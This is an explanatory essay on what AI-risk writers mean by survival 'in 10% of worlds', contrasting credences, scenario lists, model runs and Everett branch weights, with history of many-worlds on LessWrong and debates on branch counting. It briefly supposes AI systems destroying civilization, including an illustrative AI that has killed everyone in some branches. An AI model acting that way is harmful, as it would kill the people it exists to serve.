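# Many-worlds quantum mechanics and talk of the "fraction of worlds" that survive AI

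## What does "humanity survives in 10% of worlds" mean?

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often give a probability as a share of worlds. Someone who thinks humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of machines smarter than people may write that we survive "in 10% of worlds" or "in 10% of timelines". Usually the writer means only that probability. But according to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett's work in 1957, many worlds really exist, and every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a different world. The share of worlds in which humanity survives would then be a physical quantity that does not depend on anyone's opinion, and it could be very different from the writer's 10%.

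Some writers make clear which kind of world they mean. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI alignment (the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend), wrote of the "last surviving possible worlds with any significant shred of subjective probability". The words "possible" and "subjective" show that he meant possibilities to which he assigned probabilities. Others leave such words out. On LessWrong, a forum where much of this writing appears, one reader noticed that people kept contrasting worlds where alignment is fairly easy with those where it is really hard, and asked what theory of many worlds they had in mind. Most people who replied thought that quantum mechanics had almost nothing to do with it.

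The idiom is still common. In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) uses "In this world" to introduce a future in which an AI destroys civilization on its operator's orders. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander predicts what will happen "in most timelines". Neither phrase has much to do with physics, and the two don't quite mean the same thing. Someone who says "10% of worlds" could be stating a degree of belief, counting scenarios or model runs, measuring physical branches of the universe, or imagining history run over again. The 10% would depend on a different fact in each case.

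### Degrees of belief

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A possible world is a complete way things might be. People use possible worlds to reason about what they do not know, and these worlds need not physically exist. A person divides a total credence of 1 among all the possible worlds, giving more to the ones they think are more likely. Their credence in human survival is the total they give to the worlds where humanity survives.

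As an invented example, suppose someone gives credence 0.2 to alignment being easy and 0.8 to its being hard. She thinks humanity has a 40% chance of surviving if it is easy and a 2.5% chance if it is hard. Her credence in survival is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1. She might say that we survive in 10% of worlds, and that alignment was easy in most of the surviving worlds (0.08 of the 0.1). She would be describing her own uncertainty and how it depends on the difficulty of alignment, without making any claim about physics.

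Her "10%" accurately reports her credence if she is as confident that humanity will survive as she would be of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. The usual test of a credence is to ask what she would pay for a bet, which works badly here because money is no use to her if humanity dies out. Even if her report is accurate, she may have poor reasons for her credence.

Public estimates of "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, make most sense as credences. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. If these were measurements of the share of physical worlds in which the same disaster happens, Yampolskiy and Musk could not both be right, and it is unclear how either could have measured it.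 Hinton himself said of such estimates that people are "just giving you their gut feeling".

A few writers make the link explicit. *We made a map of the doom debate*, written to find a framework that people with very different views could share, explains a "set of worlds" as the "credence that we live in" a world of that kind. Strictly speaking, a set of worlds differs from the credence someone places on it, since two people can agree about which worlds count as driven by AI and disagree completely about how likely they are. But the explanation shows that the paper uses "worlds" to talk about credence.

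Alexander's "most timelines" also means more than half of his credence. He defines a "superhuman gap", which opens when AI can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and closes when AI clearly outthinks the best human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than one year, 50% that it lasts less than four, and 75% that it lasts less than ten. His median for the gap is shorter than his median for the time AI will need to spread through the economy, so he concludes that in most timelines superhuman intelligence comes before the spreading is finished. Comparing medians doesn't strictly guarantee this, though it does for distributions of ordinary shape.

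In AI writing, "timelines" more often means forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. A person with "short timelines" expects it soon. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* uses both words when it describes the worst cases as "worlds with short timelines", a sudden jump in AI capability, and no luck in getting well-behaved systems from ordinary training. In that phrase, "worlds" means possibilities and "timelines" refers to when advanced AI arrives, so neither word means parallel universes.

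### Scenarios and model runs

Sometimes the worlds are scenarios that an author has listed. Borretti's map starts from the present and branches on a series of questions, such as whether we reach superintelligence and whether we solve alignment, until it reaches ten end points. Two of the ten have "Doom" in their names. That share depends on how finely Borretti divided the futures, so it doesn't mean humanity has a 20% chance of doom. Splitting one of the other eight into three would lower the share to one in six without changing anyone's danger. To get a probability from the list, someone has to assign a credence to each scenario.

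*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from a two-premise argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. It sorts the ways humanity might survive into a taxonomy of "survival stories" and uses the taxonomy to estimate the probability of doom. The estimate still depends on judgments about how plausible each story is.

In a computer model, the share can at least be exact. Suppose a forecaster writes a simulation that randomly draws an arrival date for advanced AI and a difficulty for alignment, then calculates the outcome. Humanity survives in 1,000 of 10,000 runs. "We survive in 10% of worlds" is then true of the model, and anyone with the code can check it. But she chose how often the program should draw "alignment is hard" based only on her own beliefs, so the 10% is largely her own credence.

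### Branches of the quantum state

If the worlds are physical, the 10% figure has to come from quantum mechanics.

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its state. A state can be a sum of components, each of which would, on its own, describe the system as having some definite property. Physicists call such a sum a superposition. Each component comes with an amplitude, which is a complex number. Take the spin of an electron, which a detector always finds to be either "up" or "down". If an experimenter prepares the electron with its spin pointing about 37 degrees away from vertical, its state is

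√0.9 |up⟩ + √0.1 |down⟩

The amplitudes are roughly 0.949 for "up" and 0.316 for "down". Under the Born rule, the probability of a quantum outcome is its amplitude squared (for a complex amplitude, the square of its size). So the chance of "up" is 0.9 and the chance of "down" is 0.1. An experimenter who repeats the measurement on 10,000 electrons should see about 9,000 ups. Physicists use this rule whatever they think quantum mechanics means.

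Interpretations of quantum mechanics disagree about what happens to the component that the experimenter does not see. On the traditional account, the state collapses, so one outcome happens and the other component disappears. On the many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse. The detector, and then the experimenter, become part of the superposition. Once contact with their surroundings has stopped the two components from interfering, there are two nearly independent histories, one with each result, called Everett branches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised 2026) defines a world of this kind as all the large-scale objects there are, "stars, cities, people, grains of sand", in a definite state that classical physics could describe.

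The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude, and the weights of all branches add up to 1. In the example, the "up" history has weight 0.9 and the "down" history has weight 0.1. An experimenter in the "down" history cannot tell from any observation she makes there that her branch has the lower weight. Counting the two outcomes equally, instead of by weight, would give each a half, which is not what experiments find. To agree with the physics, "10% of branches" has to mean 10% of the weight.

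Both results occur, so it isn't obvious why weight should have anything to do with probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the connection as a postulate that an observer should set her subjective probability for an outcome in proportion to the total weight of the worlds that contain it. Other theorists have tried to derive the rule from something more basic. On either approach, her subjective probability is about which branch she is in, which she does not know after the measurement until she looks at the detector.

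On this reading, "humanity survives in 10% of worlds" is true if the branches with living humans in them, at some agreed date, hold a tenth of the total weight of the branches that divide from some earlier moment. The speaker has to name that moment. If it is this morning, the relevant branches all share the AI companies and computer chips that existed this morning. If it is 1900, they may include histories in which nobody built a computer until much later, and the share could be quite different. Once the moment is fixed, the share is a fact about the quantum state and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but nobody knows how to calculate it.

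### Replays of history

A speaker may instead be imagining that if history were replayed many times from some date, humanity would survive in one replay out of ten. What would make this true depends on what the speaker allows to change between replays.

If nothing changes between replays and the laws of physics are deterministic, every replay is identical, and humanity survives in all of them or in none. If only quantum chance differs, then over many replays the share in which humanity survives should settle near the branch weight. This holds even if only one world exists, because it requires only the Born rule. A historian probably means something looser, such as replays in which a different person runs a laboratory or a treaty passes by two votes. The share then measures how much the outcome depends on accidents of that size, and the historian has to decide which accidents to include.

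### A digit of pi and a quantum coin

The difference between credence and branch weight is easiest to see in two bets. *Quantum immortality*, an essay on AI risk and survival across branches, has a related thought experiment that compares an unknown digit of pi with quantum coins.

Suppose a woman holds two tickets. One pays $100 if the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. She has no reason to favor any of the ten possible digits, so her credence in a 7 is 0.1. The other pays $100 if the electron described above comes out "down". By the Born rule, her credence in that is also 0.1. If she cares only about her average winnings, she values the tickets equally, at $10 each.

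If the many-worlds interpretation is true, then after the electron goes through the detector, she is $100 richer in branches with a total weight of 0.1 and gets nothing in branches with a total weight of 0.9. The trillionth digit of pi is the same in every branch, so the digit ticket wins in all of them or in none. She has a credence of 0.1 that its winning weight is 1 and a credence of 0.9 that it is 0. The average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, the same as for the electron ticket, which is why the two tickets have the same price.

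Her ignorance about the digit is settled uncertainty, meaning ignorance of a fact that is the same in every branch from now on. The words "from now on" matter because, if she had let a quantum random number generator choose which digit to bet on, she would hold tickets on different digits in different branches, and would win in some and lose in others. The uncertainty is settled only because the ticket already names the digit and the value.

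More information would also affect the two bets differently. With enough computing power, she could work out the digit tonight, and her credence would go to 0 or 1 even though only her knowledge had changed. With the electron, if the many-worlds interpretation is right, she could know the complete quantum state in advance and the price of the ticket would still be $10 under the Born rule.

Much of people's uncertainty about AI is more like uncertainty about the digit than about the electron. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* says that "we collectively don't know how hard alignment is" and recommends spreading one's bets over different possible worlds, which is sound advice about credence. But if the methods that companies are about to use cannot align the systems they are about to build, that is true in every branch from here, just as the digit, if it is 7, is 7 in every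 branch. (The analogy is imperfect, because pi could not have had a different digit, whereas alignment might have been easier if the field had taken another path decades ago.) The credence of 0.2 that alignment is easy, in the invented example above, therefore does not mean that it is easy in a fifth of the branches.

A writer who compares a risk to a coin flip could have either sort of uncertainty. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, believes there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, odds he calls "comparable to a coin flip" in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He says he is not claiming precision, and he gives this figure because several of the most basic debates about the future and safety of AI remain unresolved. To the extent that those debates concern facts that already hold, he is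 uncertain about something already settled, rather than about a chance event like a coin flip. He also thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. Those choices could differ from one branch to another or be much the same in nearly all of them, and a credence of 50% is compatible with either.

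## How did many-worlds enter the language of AI risk?

In 1957 Hugh Everett published the theory now called many-worlds, which he had developed in his doctoral work at Princeton. He applied the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum state changes over time, to observers as well as to the things they measure, and he wrote of "relative states" rather than "many worlds". Most physicists ignored him for more than a decade. In 1970 the American physicist Bryce DeWitt described the theory in *Physics Today* as one in which the world constantly splits into copies of itself. In 1973 he co-edited the collection of papers that made "many-worlds interpretation" the usual name.

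Two physicists brought many-worlds to a wider public in the 1990s. David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing at Oxford, argued in his 1997 book *The Fabric of Reality* that experiments with single particles already reveal parallel universes, and that a quantum computer would divide its work among them. Google's Hartmut Neven appealed to the same idea when he announced a new quantum chip in 2024, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who later campaigned on AI risk, treated Everett's worlds as one level of a much larger multiverse. He also polled physicists on the question in 1997, and Jedlička and Kos (2020), in *A survey on foundational issues*, trace the tradition of such polls to his.

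Many-worlds entered discussions of AI risk through Yudkowsky. In 2008 he was writing a long series of essays on how to reason well, and he spent much of that spring writing about quantum physics. The essays appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias and moved to LessWrong when that forum opened the next year. Many people who learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky therefore learned about many-worlds in the same place.

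### What Yudkowsky argued

Physicists accept that small things such as atoms can be in superpositions. Yudkowsky argued that if the same equation holds at every size, detectors and people enter superpositions too, and the other worlds follow from that one law. Removing those worlds requires a second law that deletes all but one component of the superposition. *Rationality Reading Group*, an essay-by-essay summary, recounts Yudkowsky's objection that this would be the only law in physics to act faster than light and the only one that is not linear.

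Critics often object that many-worlds posits more universes than necessary. Yudkowsky answered that Occam's razor, stated in terms of probability, penalizes longer laws regardless of how many things they produce. In one common version, a hypothesis's prior probability halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that generates its predictions. If the collapse rule took 20 extra bits to write down (an invented figure), the theory with collapse would start out about a million (2²⁰) times less probable than the theory without it.

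Yudkowsky chose this example to show that scientific custom and correct reasoning can disagree. No current experiment can distinguish many-worlds from collapse, so by custom a physicist may believe either. Yudkowsky thought that probability theory doesn't allow this choice, because the simpler hypothesis is more probable when the evidence is equal. He imagined a history in which physicists had thought of many-worlds first, and argued that anyone who then proposed collapse would look like a crank. He concluded that many-worlds "wins outright" on current evidence, though new physical evidence could reopen the question. He admitted that he could not explain the Born rule, and he distrusted attempts to derive it from decision theory.

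Yudkowsky was much more cautious about the consequences for ordinary life. "It all adds up to normality", he wrote, a motto he took from Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine*. He argued that many-worlds doesn't change what a sensible person should do, just as a new theory of gravity doesn't stop apples from falling. Decisions don't cause people to split; a rock splits just as often. Buckling a seat belt doesn't make another self leave it off. He advised anyone planning a strange strategy because of many-worlds to drop it.

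Yudkowsky wrote that a person should almost always decide the same way whether something has a 90% probability or will happen in 9 out of 10 worlds, and that picturing the worlds may help because people handle probabilities badly. This is reasonable advice for making decisions, but it also teaches readers to restate any probability as a share of worlds, even a probability about a digit of pi, which is the same in every world.

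### How many people came to believe it

In 2012 Scott Alexander, who then posted on LessWrong as Yvain, asked the forum's readers how probable they thought many-worlds was. *2012 survey results* reports a mean of 51.6% and a median of 55% from 1,005 answers. The middle half of the answers ranged from 25% to 80%, so Yudkowsky had not persuaded everyone that the debate was over.

Knowing the physics made little difference. Respondents who said they could solve the Schrödinger equation gave many-worlds an average probability of 54.3%, against 51.3% for those who could not. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). People who had been in the community longer believed in many-worlds more. The essays may have persuaded them, or the doubters may have left, but a single survey isn't enough to tell which.

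Physicists are less keen on many-worlds. In 2025 the journal *Nature* sent a survey to over 15,000 authors of recent work involving quantum mechanics, and asked people attending a centenary meeting to take part as well. It received more than 1,100 replies. Many-worlds was the favorite of 15%, while 36% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach that most textbooks teach, and 17% preferred "epistemic" views, on which the quantum state describes what someone knows. Only 24% of respondents thought their own favorite was correct; the others called it adequate or useful. The low response rate (around 7%) makes the exact shares uncertain. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found a mixture of views at every career stage, so there is no sign that younger physicists have settled on many-worlds.

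Specialists in quantum foundations don't look very different, though the evidence is thin. In a poll of 33 people at a 2011 conference on the subject, 18% chose Everett's interpretation. *A poll on the foundations of quantum theory* (2013) warns that such a group may be a highly biased sample of physicists, and some of the 33 were philosophers or mathematicians.

The result is similar among philosophers. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions (1,785 is the total for the whole survey, not the quantum question). *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics* (2025) reports that, on quantum mechanics, 19% favored many-worlds, 22% hidden variables, 17% collapse and 13% epistemic views, while 24% were agnostic.

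The 51.6% figure isn't directly comparable with 15% or 19%, because Alexander asked for a probability and the other pollsters asked people to pick a view. Someone who gave many-worlds 40% and each of four rivals 15% would count as a supporter in *Nature*'s poll but would lower the LessWrong average. The median gives a fairer comparison, since at least half of the LessWrong respondents put many-worlds at 55% or higher and would presumably have picked it from a list. That is more than three times the share of *Nature*'s physicists who picked it.

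### Was the confidence justified?

Deutsch and others compare many-worlds with Copernican astronomy. In both cases, they say, the equations point to a bigger universe, and people resist because they want to be at the center of it. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* (2012), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted much of this. He agreed that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if the theory holds for the whole universe and no discovery ever changes it, but he questioned those conditions.

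It is hard to imagine a discovery that would put the Earth back at the center of the solar system. It is easy to name one that would sink many-worlds. Aaronson's example was a proposed test of whether an object can be in a superposition of two measurably different gravitational fields. Quantum mechanics had never faced a test in that regime. He expected it to pass, but if the interference failed to appear, the parallel universes might vanish with a single experiment. On whether quantum mechanics extends all the way up to everyday life and the gravity of the entire universe, as many-worlds requires, he would not give odds much more informative than 50/50. (The average LessWrong reader, as it happens, was at about the same place.)

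Aaronson also asked from whose standpoint it is parochial to favor our own branch. A person can imagine watching the Earth go round the Sun from above the solar system, but nobody can step outside the quantum state to look at all the branches, at least not without breaking the rules that produce them.

Readers objected to both points. One suggested that a being outside our universe could simulate our physics on a computer and inspect every branch. Egan wondered how much a failed interference experiment would prove, because gravity might act like any other environment and cause ordinary decoherence, leaving the quantum laws intact. Aaronson replied that if such decoherence were irreversible for some fundamental reason, physicists could explain everything they see without mentioning parallel copies, and he would no longer feel forced to believe in them. He thereby conceded that the experiment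 might not refute many-worlds, even though it would remove his reason for accepting it.

By 2021, in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Aaronson accepted the label "Many-Worlder" only in a limited sense. In fifteen years of teaching, he had found that Everett's picture helped most students more than its rivals did. He thought current physics could not settle whether the other branches are real in the way ours is.

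On LessWrong, a reader with a physics degree reported that trained physicists tended to be highly skeptical of calling many-worlds the only rational choice. Several critics thought Yudkowsky was too sure of many-worlds but had no objection to the view itself. Others asked what it could mean to call one theory more probable than another when both predict the same observations. A defender replied that nobody could test a theory in which every electron contains a tiny, undetectable angel, yet everyone would rightly think it less likely than the same theory without angels.

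The angel is a good reply to the general complaint, but it doesn't help with the Born rule. If a many-worlds theorist has to add that rule by hand, it counts toward the length of the theory. Suppose that 15 of the 20 bits in the example above state the probabilities, and that many-worlds needs those 15 bits too. Its advantage then falls from about a million to 2⁵, or 32. In *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, Bruce (2004) had already set out the objection that if many-worlds needs a new physical assumption, it is more sensible to choose a rival that also needs one but doesn't involve a vast number of universes. He added that the objection had become harder to refute. One LessWrong reader claimed to be able to derive the rule from the existence of branches with stable probabilities, but conceded that getting to such branches was the hard part. Yudkowsky was right about how Occam's razor works, but much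 too confident that he knew the length of the two theories.

### Steve Jobs and the "nearby" branch

By 2011 LessWrong readers were talking about branches in discussions far from physics. Steve Jobs died that October, having put off surgery for pancreatic cancer for about nine months while he tried other treatments. In a discussion titled *[LINK] Why did Steve Jobs choose not to effectively treat his cancer?*, one commenter defended him by arguing that cancers of his type usually grow slowly. If waiting would have worked for most such patients, Jobs could have been more rational than he appeared "in this particular Everett branch".

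Another reader answered that in that case Jobs had made a good bet and lost, which had almost nothing to do with Everett branches. The commenter tried to make the physics relevant by imagining changes to random quantum events and asking how many each alternative would take. The commenter estimated that a different decision by Jobs would need the fewest changes, a milder cancer or none would need more, and a completely different cancer would need so many that the patient might no longer count as Steve Jobs.

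Others thought this got the physics wrong. One wrote that Jobs would have made the same decision in nearby branches, and that if all the branches since his diagnosis covered a football field, those in which he chose differently would amount to a single blade of grass. Another pointed out that how much a difference matters to people is a poor guide to the distance between quantum states, since a branch in which everyone has just died where they stood is much nearer to ours than one in which everyone is alive and a centimeter to the left.

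A critic then said that, in plain English, the commenter meant Jobs was more likely to have changed his mind about treatment than to have escaped pancreatic cancer. The evidence for that would be ordinary statistics about patients and their choices, so restating the claim in terms of amplitudes only made it harder to support. The commenter agreed and acknowledged that likely alternatives may have no relationship with nearby branches. "If I hadn't become a chemist I would probably have been a biologist" can be true without implying anything about how close the two lives are as quantum states.

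The philosopher David Lewis gave an account of counterfactual sentences that needs no physics. IAI's *Infinite possibilities, infinite worlds* explains that, on his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the A-worlds that are most relevantly similar to ours. A speaker can treat jobs and tumors as relevant and ignore the position of every atom. The commenter had applied Lewis's idea of closeness to Everett's worlds. Another reader explained that even the physical distance between branches depends on when someone measures it. A branch in which Jobs was never born was very near to ours around the time of his conception, and small differences had been growing ever since.

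### Did the idiom come from physics at all?

People could have come to talk about "worlds where we survive" without learning many-worlds from Yudkowsky, because the vocabulary existed long before he wrote about quantum mechanics. Leibniz wrote of possible worlds three centuries ago, and in the 1960s Saul Kripke and other logicians used them to build a formal theory of necessity and possibility. In 1954, three years before Everett published, the statistician Leonard Savage based his theory of rational choice on "states of the world", complete descriptions to which a person assigns probabilities. Philosophers still treat possible worlds and quantum mechanics as separate subjects. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists one question on whether possible worlds are concrete, abstract or nonexistent, and another on how to interpret quantum mechanics.

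The two kinds of talk appeared together before LessWrong existed. A post called *Plurality of Worlds*, on an e-mail list for people interested in multiverses, introduced readers to Lewis and Kripke. The writer remarked that nearly everyone uses the weaker kind of possible world, as in "I can see a world in which peace exists."

The LessWrong reader who wondered about the forum's easy and hard worlds also asked where the habit came from, in *what to read on the informal multi world model*. Two replies explained it without relying on quantum mechanics. One person thought the wording probably came from modal logic, citing C. I. Lewis in 1943 after a quick search, and would keep using it regardless of their views on quantum mechanics. Another explained the worlds as the outcomes of a probabilistic model and thought most users had picked up the usage "via osmosis". These are two people's guesses,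 and people who picked up the usage by osmosis can't reliably say where it came from.

Someone could get better evidence by counting phrases such as "in most worlds" on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, month by month, before and after the essays of 2008. If the essays were responsible, the rate should jump there and stay flat among statisticians, poker players and others who had never read them. A survey could also ask people how often they use the idiom and how much they believe in many-worlds. A strong link would favor physics as the source, though not conclusively, since the same readers also learned their Bayesian statistics from Yudkowsky. Alexander's survey recorded a thousand readers' beliefs about many-worlds, but he did not ask how they talked. About a quarter of his respondents had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's essays, so many could have picked up the idiom there.

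The available evidence suggests that the older sources, logic and statistics, are enough to explain the word "worlds" without quantum mechanics. But neither field uses the term "Everett branch", which probably reached these writers through the essays and the popular books. The physics also seems to have affected what some people take the idiom to mean. In the same LessWrong discussion, one reader asserted that a 99% chance of annihilation guarantees survivors in 1% of worlds, which would follow only if the 99% came entirely from quantum branching.

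## What is an Everett branch, and can branches be counted?

Branches can't be counted like marbles in a bag, because of the physical process that produces them. A claim such as "Humanity survives in 1% of branches" therefore can't be checked by counting.

### How one state becomes two histories

Take the electron whose weights are 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down". A detector measures it, and the detector's pointer swings left for "up" and right for "down". The Schrödinger equation acts on each component of a superposition separately, so the electron and the pointer end up in the joint state

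√0.9 |up⟩|left⟩ + √0.1 |down⟩|right⟩

Physicists call this state entangled. Neither the electron nor the pointer has a definite state of its own, but the two always match. The two components of the entangled state aren't yet separate histories, because they can still interfere. In principle, someone could bring them back together so that they reinforce or cancel each other, as the two paths of a single particle do in a double-slit experiment.

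Then an air molecule bounces off the pointer. It flies off one way if the pointer is on the left and another way if the pointer is on the right, so the molecule becomes entangled too. The remaining interference depends on the overlap between the molecule's two states, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a perfect measurement could always tell them apart. In the example, the interference term has size √0.9 × √0.1 × overlap, or 0.3 times the overlap. Suppose for illustration that each collision leaves an overlap of 0.99. The overlaps of separate molecules multiply, so after 1,000 collisions the total overlap is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, and the interference term has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.00001. In ordinary air, molecules hit a visible pointer far more than 1,000 times in a billionth of a second.

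This process is decoherence. The philosopher Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, gives the general version for one scattered particle. Decoherence happens even in empty space, where a speck of dust meets only the faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang. Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, cites a rate for this case at which, after one second, components that place the speck at positions more than about a hundredth of a millimeter apart can no longer interfere.

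Each component then evolves as if the other were not there. The electron, the pointer, the air and the experimenter's memory all correspond to "up" in one component and "down" in the other. Decoherence follows from the Schrödinger equation, so it requires no new law. It also helps explain why branches contain pointers in definite places, even though the mathematics allows many other ways to divide the state. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, explain that forces act locally, so light and air carry away information about where things are. They admit that physicists can only sketch the calculation for something as complicated as a cat.

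Whether to call these components worlds is a philosophical question. Most many-worlds theorists do, because they think anything that behaves in every respect like a world is one. Their critics want the theory to begin by specifying what physical stuff the worlds are made of.

### Why no fact fixes the number

Decoherence does not determine how many branches there are. After the measurement, one person might count two branches, one with the pointer on the left and one with it on the right. Another might also note which half of a tiny patch of the bench a speck of dust is in, and count four. Her description is just as good, because the speck's position also decoheres. If she divides each half in two again, she counts eight, and she can keep dividing, for every speck in the room, until the divisions are so fine that neighboring components interfere and no longer form separate histories. This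 limit is not sharp, because interference fades gradually and almost never reaches exactly zero.

In *Three kinds of branching universe*, Wallace (2005) concluded that the number of branches is meaningless. The number fluctuates wildly as the description becomes finer, so it is a feature of the description rather than of the world. The paper is unpublished, and Wallace warns readers not to assume he still endorses it, but he made the same point in his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*. There, as Khawaja quotes him, he wrote that the question of how many branches there are "does not, ultimately, make sense".

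The 2005 paper also argued that even if the number of successors existed, a person couldn't act on a wish for more of them, since she would have to keep track of every radioactive decay around her. Wallace compared the wish to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body.

Cutting the "up" history into more pieces changes the number of branches, but the weights of the pieces still add up to 0.9, apart from any tiny interference that remains.

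### Why simple counting gives the wrong answer

Branch counting, which gives every branch the same probability whatever its weight, would fail even if everyone agreed on one level of description. Suppose the result "down" switches on a machine that measures the spins of some other electrons, each with equal weights for its two results. Nobody cares about these extra results, but each measurement doubles the number of "down" branches, while "up" remains a single branch.

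| Extra measurements after "down" | "Down" branches | Share of "down" by count | Share of "down" by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 10% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 10% |

The machine acts after the first electron has been measured, so it cannot affect that result. Yet counting branches raises the probability of "down" from one half to nearly one. Wallace described a similar case with two coin flips, the second of which happens only if the first lands heads. Counting gives heads on the first flip a probability of one half before the second flip and two thirds after it.

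The claim that "most branches survive" would be just as easy to manipulate. Suppose humanity survives in branches with a total weight of 0.1, and the survivors agree to measure 20 spins. This multiplies the number of surviving branches by about a million (2²⁰), however many there were to start with. Surviving branches might now outnumber the others, although their total weight is still 0.1 and nobody is any safer. An AI that had killed everyone in the other branches could reverse the result by measuring 21 spins there.

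Counting also conflicts with experiments. Suppose an experimenter measures 100 electrons with the original weights, and each possible sequence of results counts as one branch. If all sequences were equally likely, she should expect about 50 ups, since fewer than one in a billion sequences contain 80 or more. Experimenters see about 90, as the Born rule predicts. The sequences with 80 or more ups hold over 99.9% of the weight.

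### From DeWitt and Graham to Kent

Instead of counting branches, Everett gave each one a measure equal to its squared amplitude. He proved that in a long series of measurements, the branches whose statistics disagree with the Born rule have a total measure close to zero. But if every branch exists, why should one matter more than another because its amplitude is larger? Everett never answered this question, having left physics before his paper came out.

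DeWitt and his student Neill Graham tried to base probability on frequencies instead. According to Blackshaw and Franklin, Graham thought Everett's measure had no clear physical meaning. In his scheme, an apparatus first measures how often a result occurs in a large collection of identically prepared systems, and an observer then reads the apparatus. Saunders credits Graham with the first statement of the counting rule, and with an alternative that agreed with the Born rule but was "clearly ad hoc".

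The physicist Adrian Kent, quoted in *Shearing Off the Tree* (Strasberg and Schindler, 2023), objected that it is not "scientifically respectable" to confirm many-worlds by neglecting what observers see in low-weight branches, unless the theory gains some further structure. By count, those observers may be the great majority. Everett's theorem shows that their total weight is small, but that justifies neglecting them only if weight is what matters. Kent is right about this, and any defense of weight has to explain why it matters.

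### Counting branches of equal amplitude

Saunders, a philosopher of physics at Oxford, revived branch counting in 2021 with a different unit. He first pointed out another fault in the old rule, which is that its count depends on the detector and not on how the experimenter prepared the electron. A real detector can register "up" in a huge number of microscopically different ways, and "down" in a huge number of others. If the experimenter turns the electron's spin until the weight of "down" falls from one in ten to one in a trillion, the old rule still gives "down" the same share of the branches. That share drops to zero only if the weight is exactly zero, which no real apparatus achieves.

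Under the new rule, all branches must have the same weight. Someone picks a small unit, say 0.001, and divides the state into histories of that weight. "Up" then contains 900 branches and "down" contains 100. If "down" sets off ten further measurements, each of its 1,024 sequences of results has a weight of about 0.0001, so about ten of them make up one unit, and "down" still contains 100 branches. With a unit of one millionth, the numbers would be 900,000 and 100,000. The totals are arbitrary, but the ratio is always nine to one, apart from a rounding error of about one unit.

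This ratio matches the Born rule because of Pythagoras's theorem. Physicists represent quantum states as arrows in an abstract space, and the arrows for decohered histories are very nearly perpendicular to one another. The squared length of a sum of perpendicular arrows is the sum of their squared lengths, so a component made of N arrows of equal length has a squared length, or weight, proportional to N.

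Saunders took the method from Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1877 needed to count the microscopic states of a gas. Boltzmann divided the space of possible positions and momenta into cells of equal volume. Changing the cell size changed the number of cells for each condition of the gas, but not the ratios between those numbers.

Critics can reply that Saunders assumes something very close to what he needs to prove, since the Born rule follows if branches of equal amplitude are equally probable. Saunders concedes that there is "something to this objection", but answers that he has at least explained why probability should depend on amplitude and not, for example, on the number of four-leaf clovers in each branch. Amplitude determines the structure of the quantum state, and therefore which branches there are. To justify treating branches of equal amplitude as equally probable, he relies on a symmetry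 argument from Deutsch's work on rational choice. This is a good defense against the charge that the unit is arbitrary, but because it needs the symmetry argument, counting doesn't establish the Born rule by itself.

Mateus Araújo asked Saunders whether he had assumed the square rather than derived it, since a different definition of length would have given the cube or some other power. Saunders replied that only the usual definition comes with a notion of right angles, without which quantum mechanics would be a different theory.

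### Khawaja's case for the old way of counting

Khawaja considers Saunders's approach the most promising one open to many-worlds theorists, but doubts that it works. Decoherence already provides a test, by which a component is a branch if it interferes with the others less than some vague threshold. Saunders groups histories by size, and his groups do not correspond to any one threshold. Khawaja also sees no reason why the number of branches must change smoothly with the state. Having an exactly definite energy, for example, is a legitimate physical property even though the slightest change to a state can destroy it.

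Khawaja's own rule gives equal credence to all the branches that fit an observer's evidence when she looks at the result. In the machine example, suppose "down" triggers just one extra measurement. If the experimenter looks at the first result before the machine runs, her credence in "down" should have been 1/2. If she waits to look until the machine has finished, two of the three branches contain "down", so her credence should be 2/3. The rule avoids Wallace's contradiction because it applies only once to each result, at the moment of observation.

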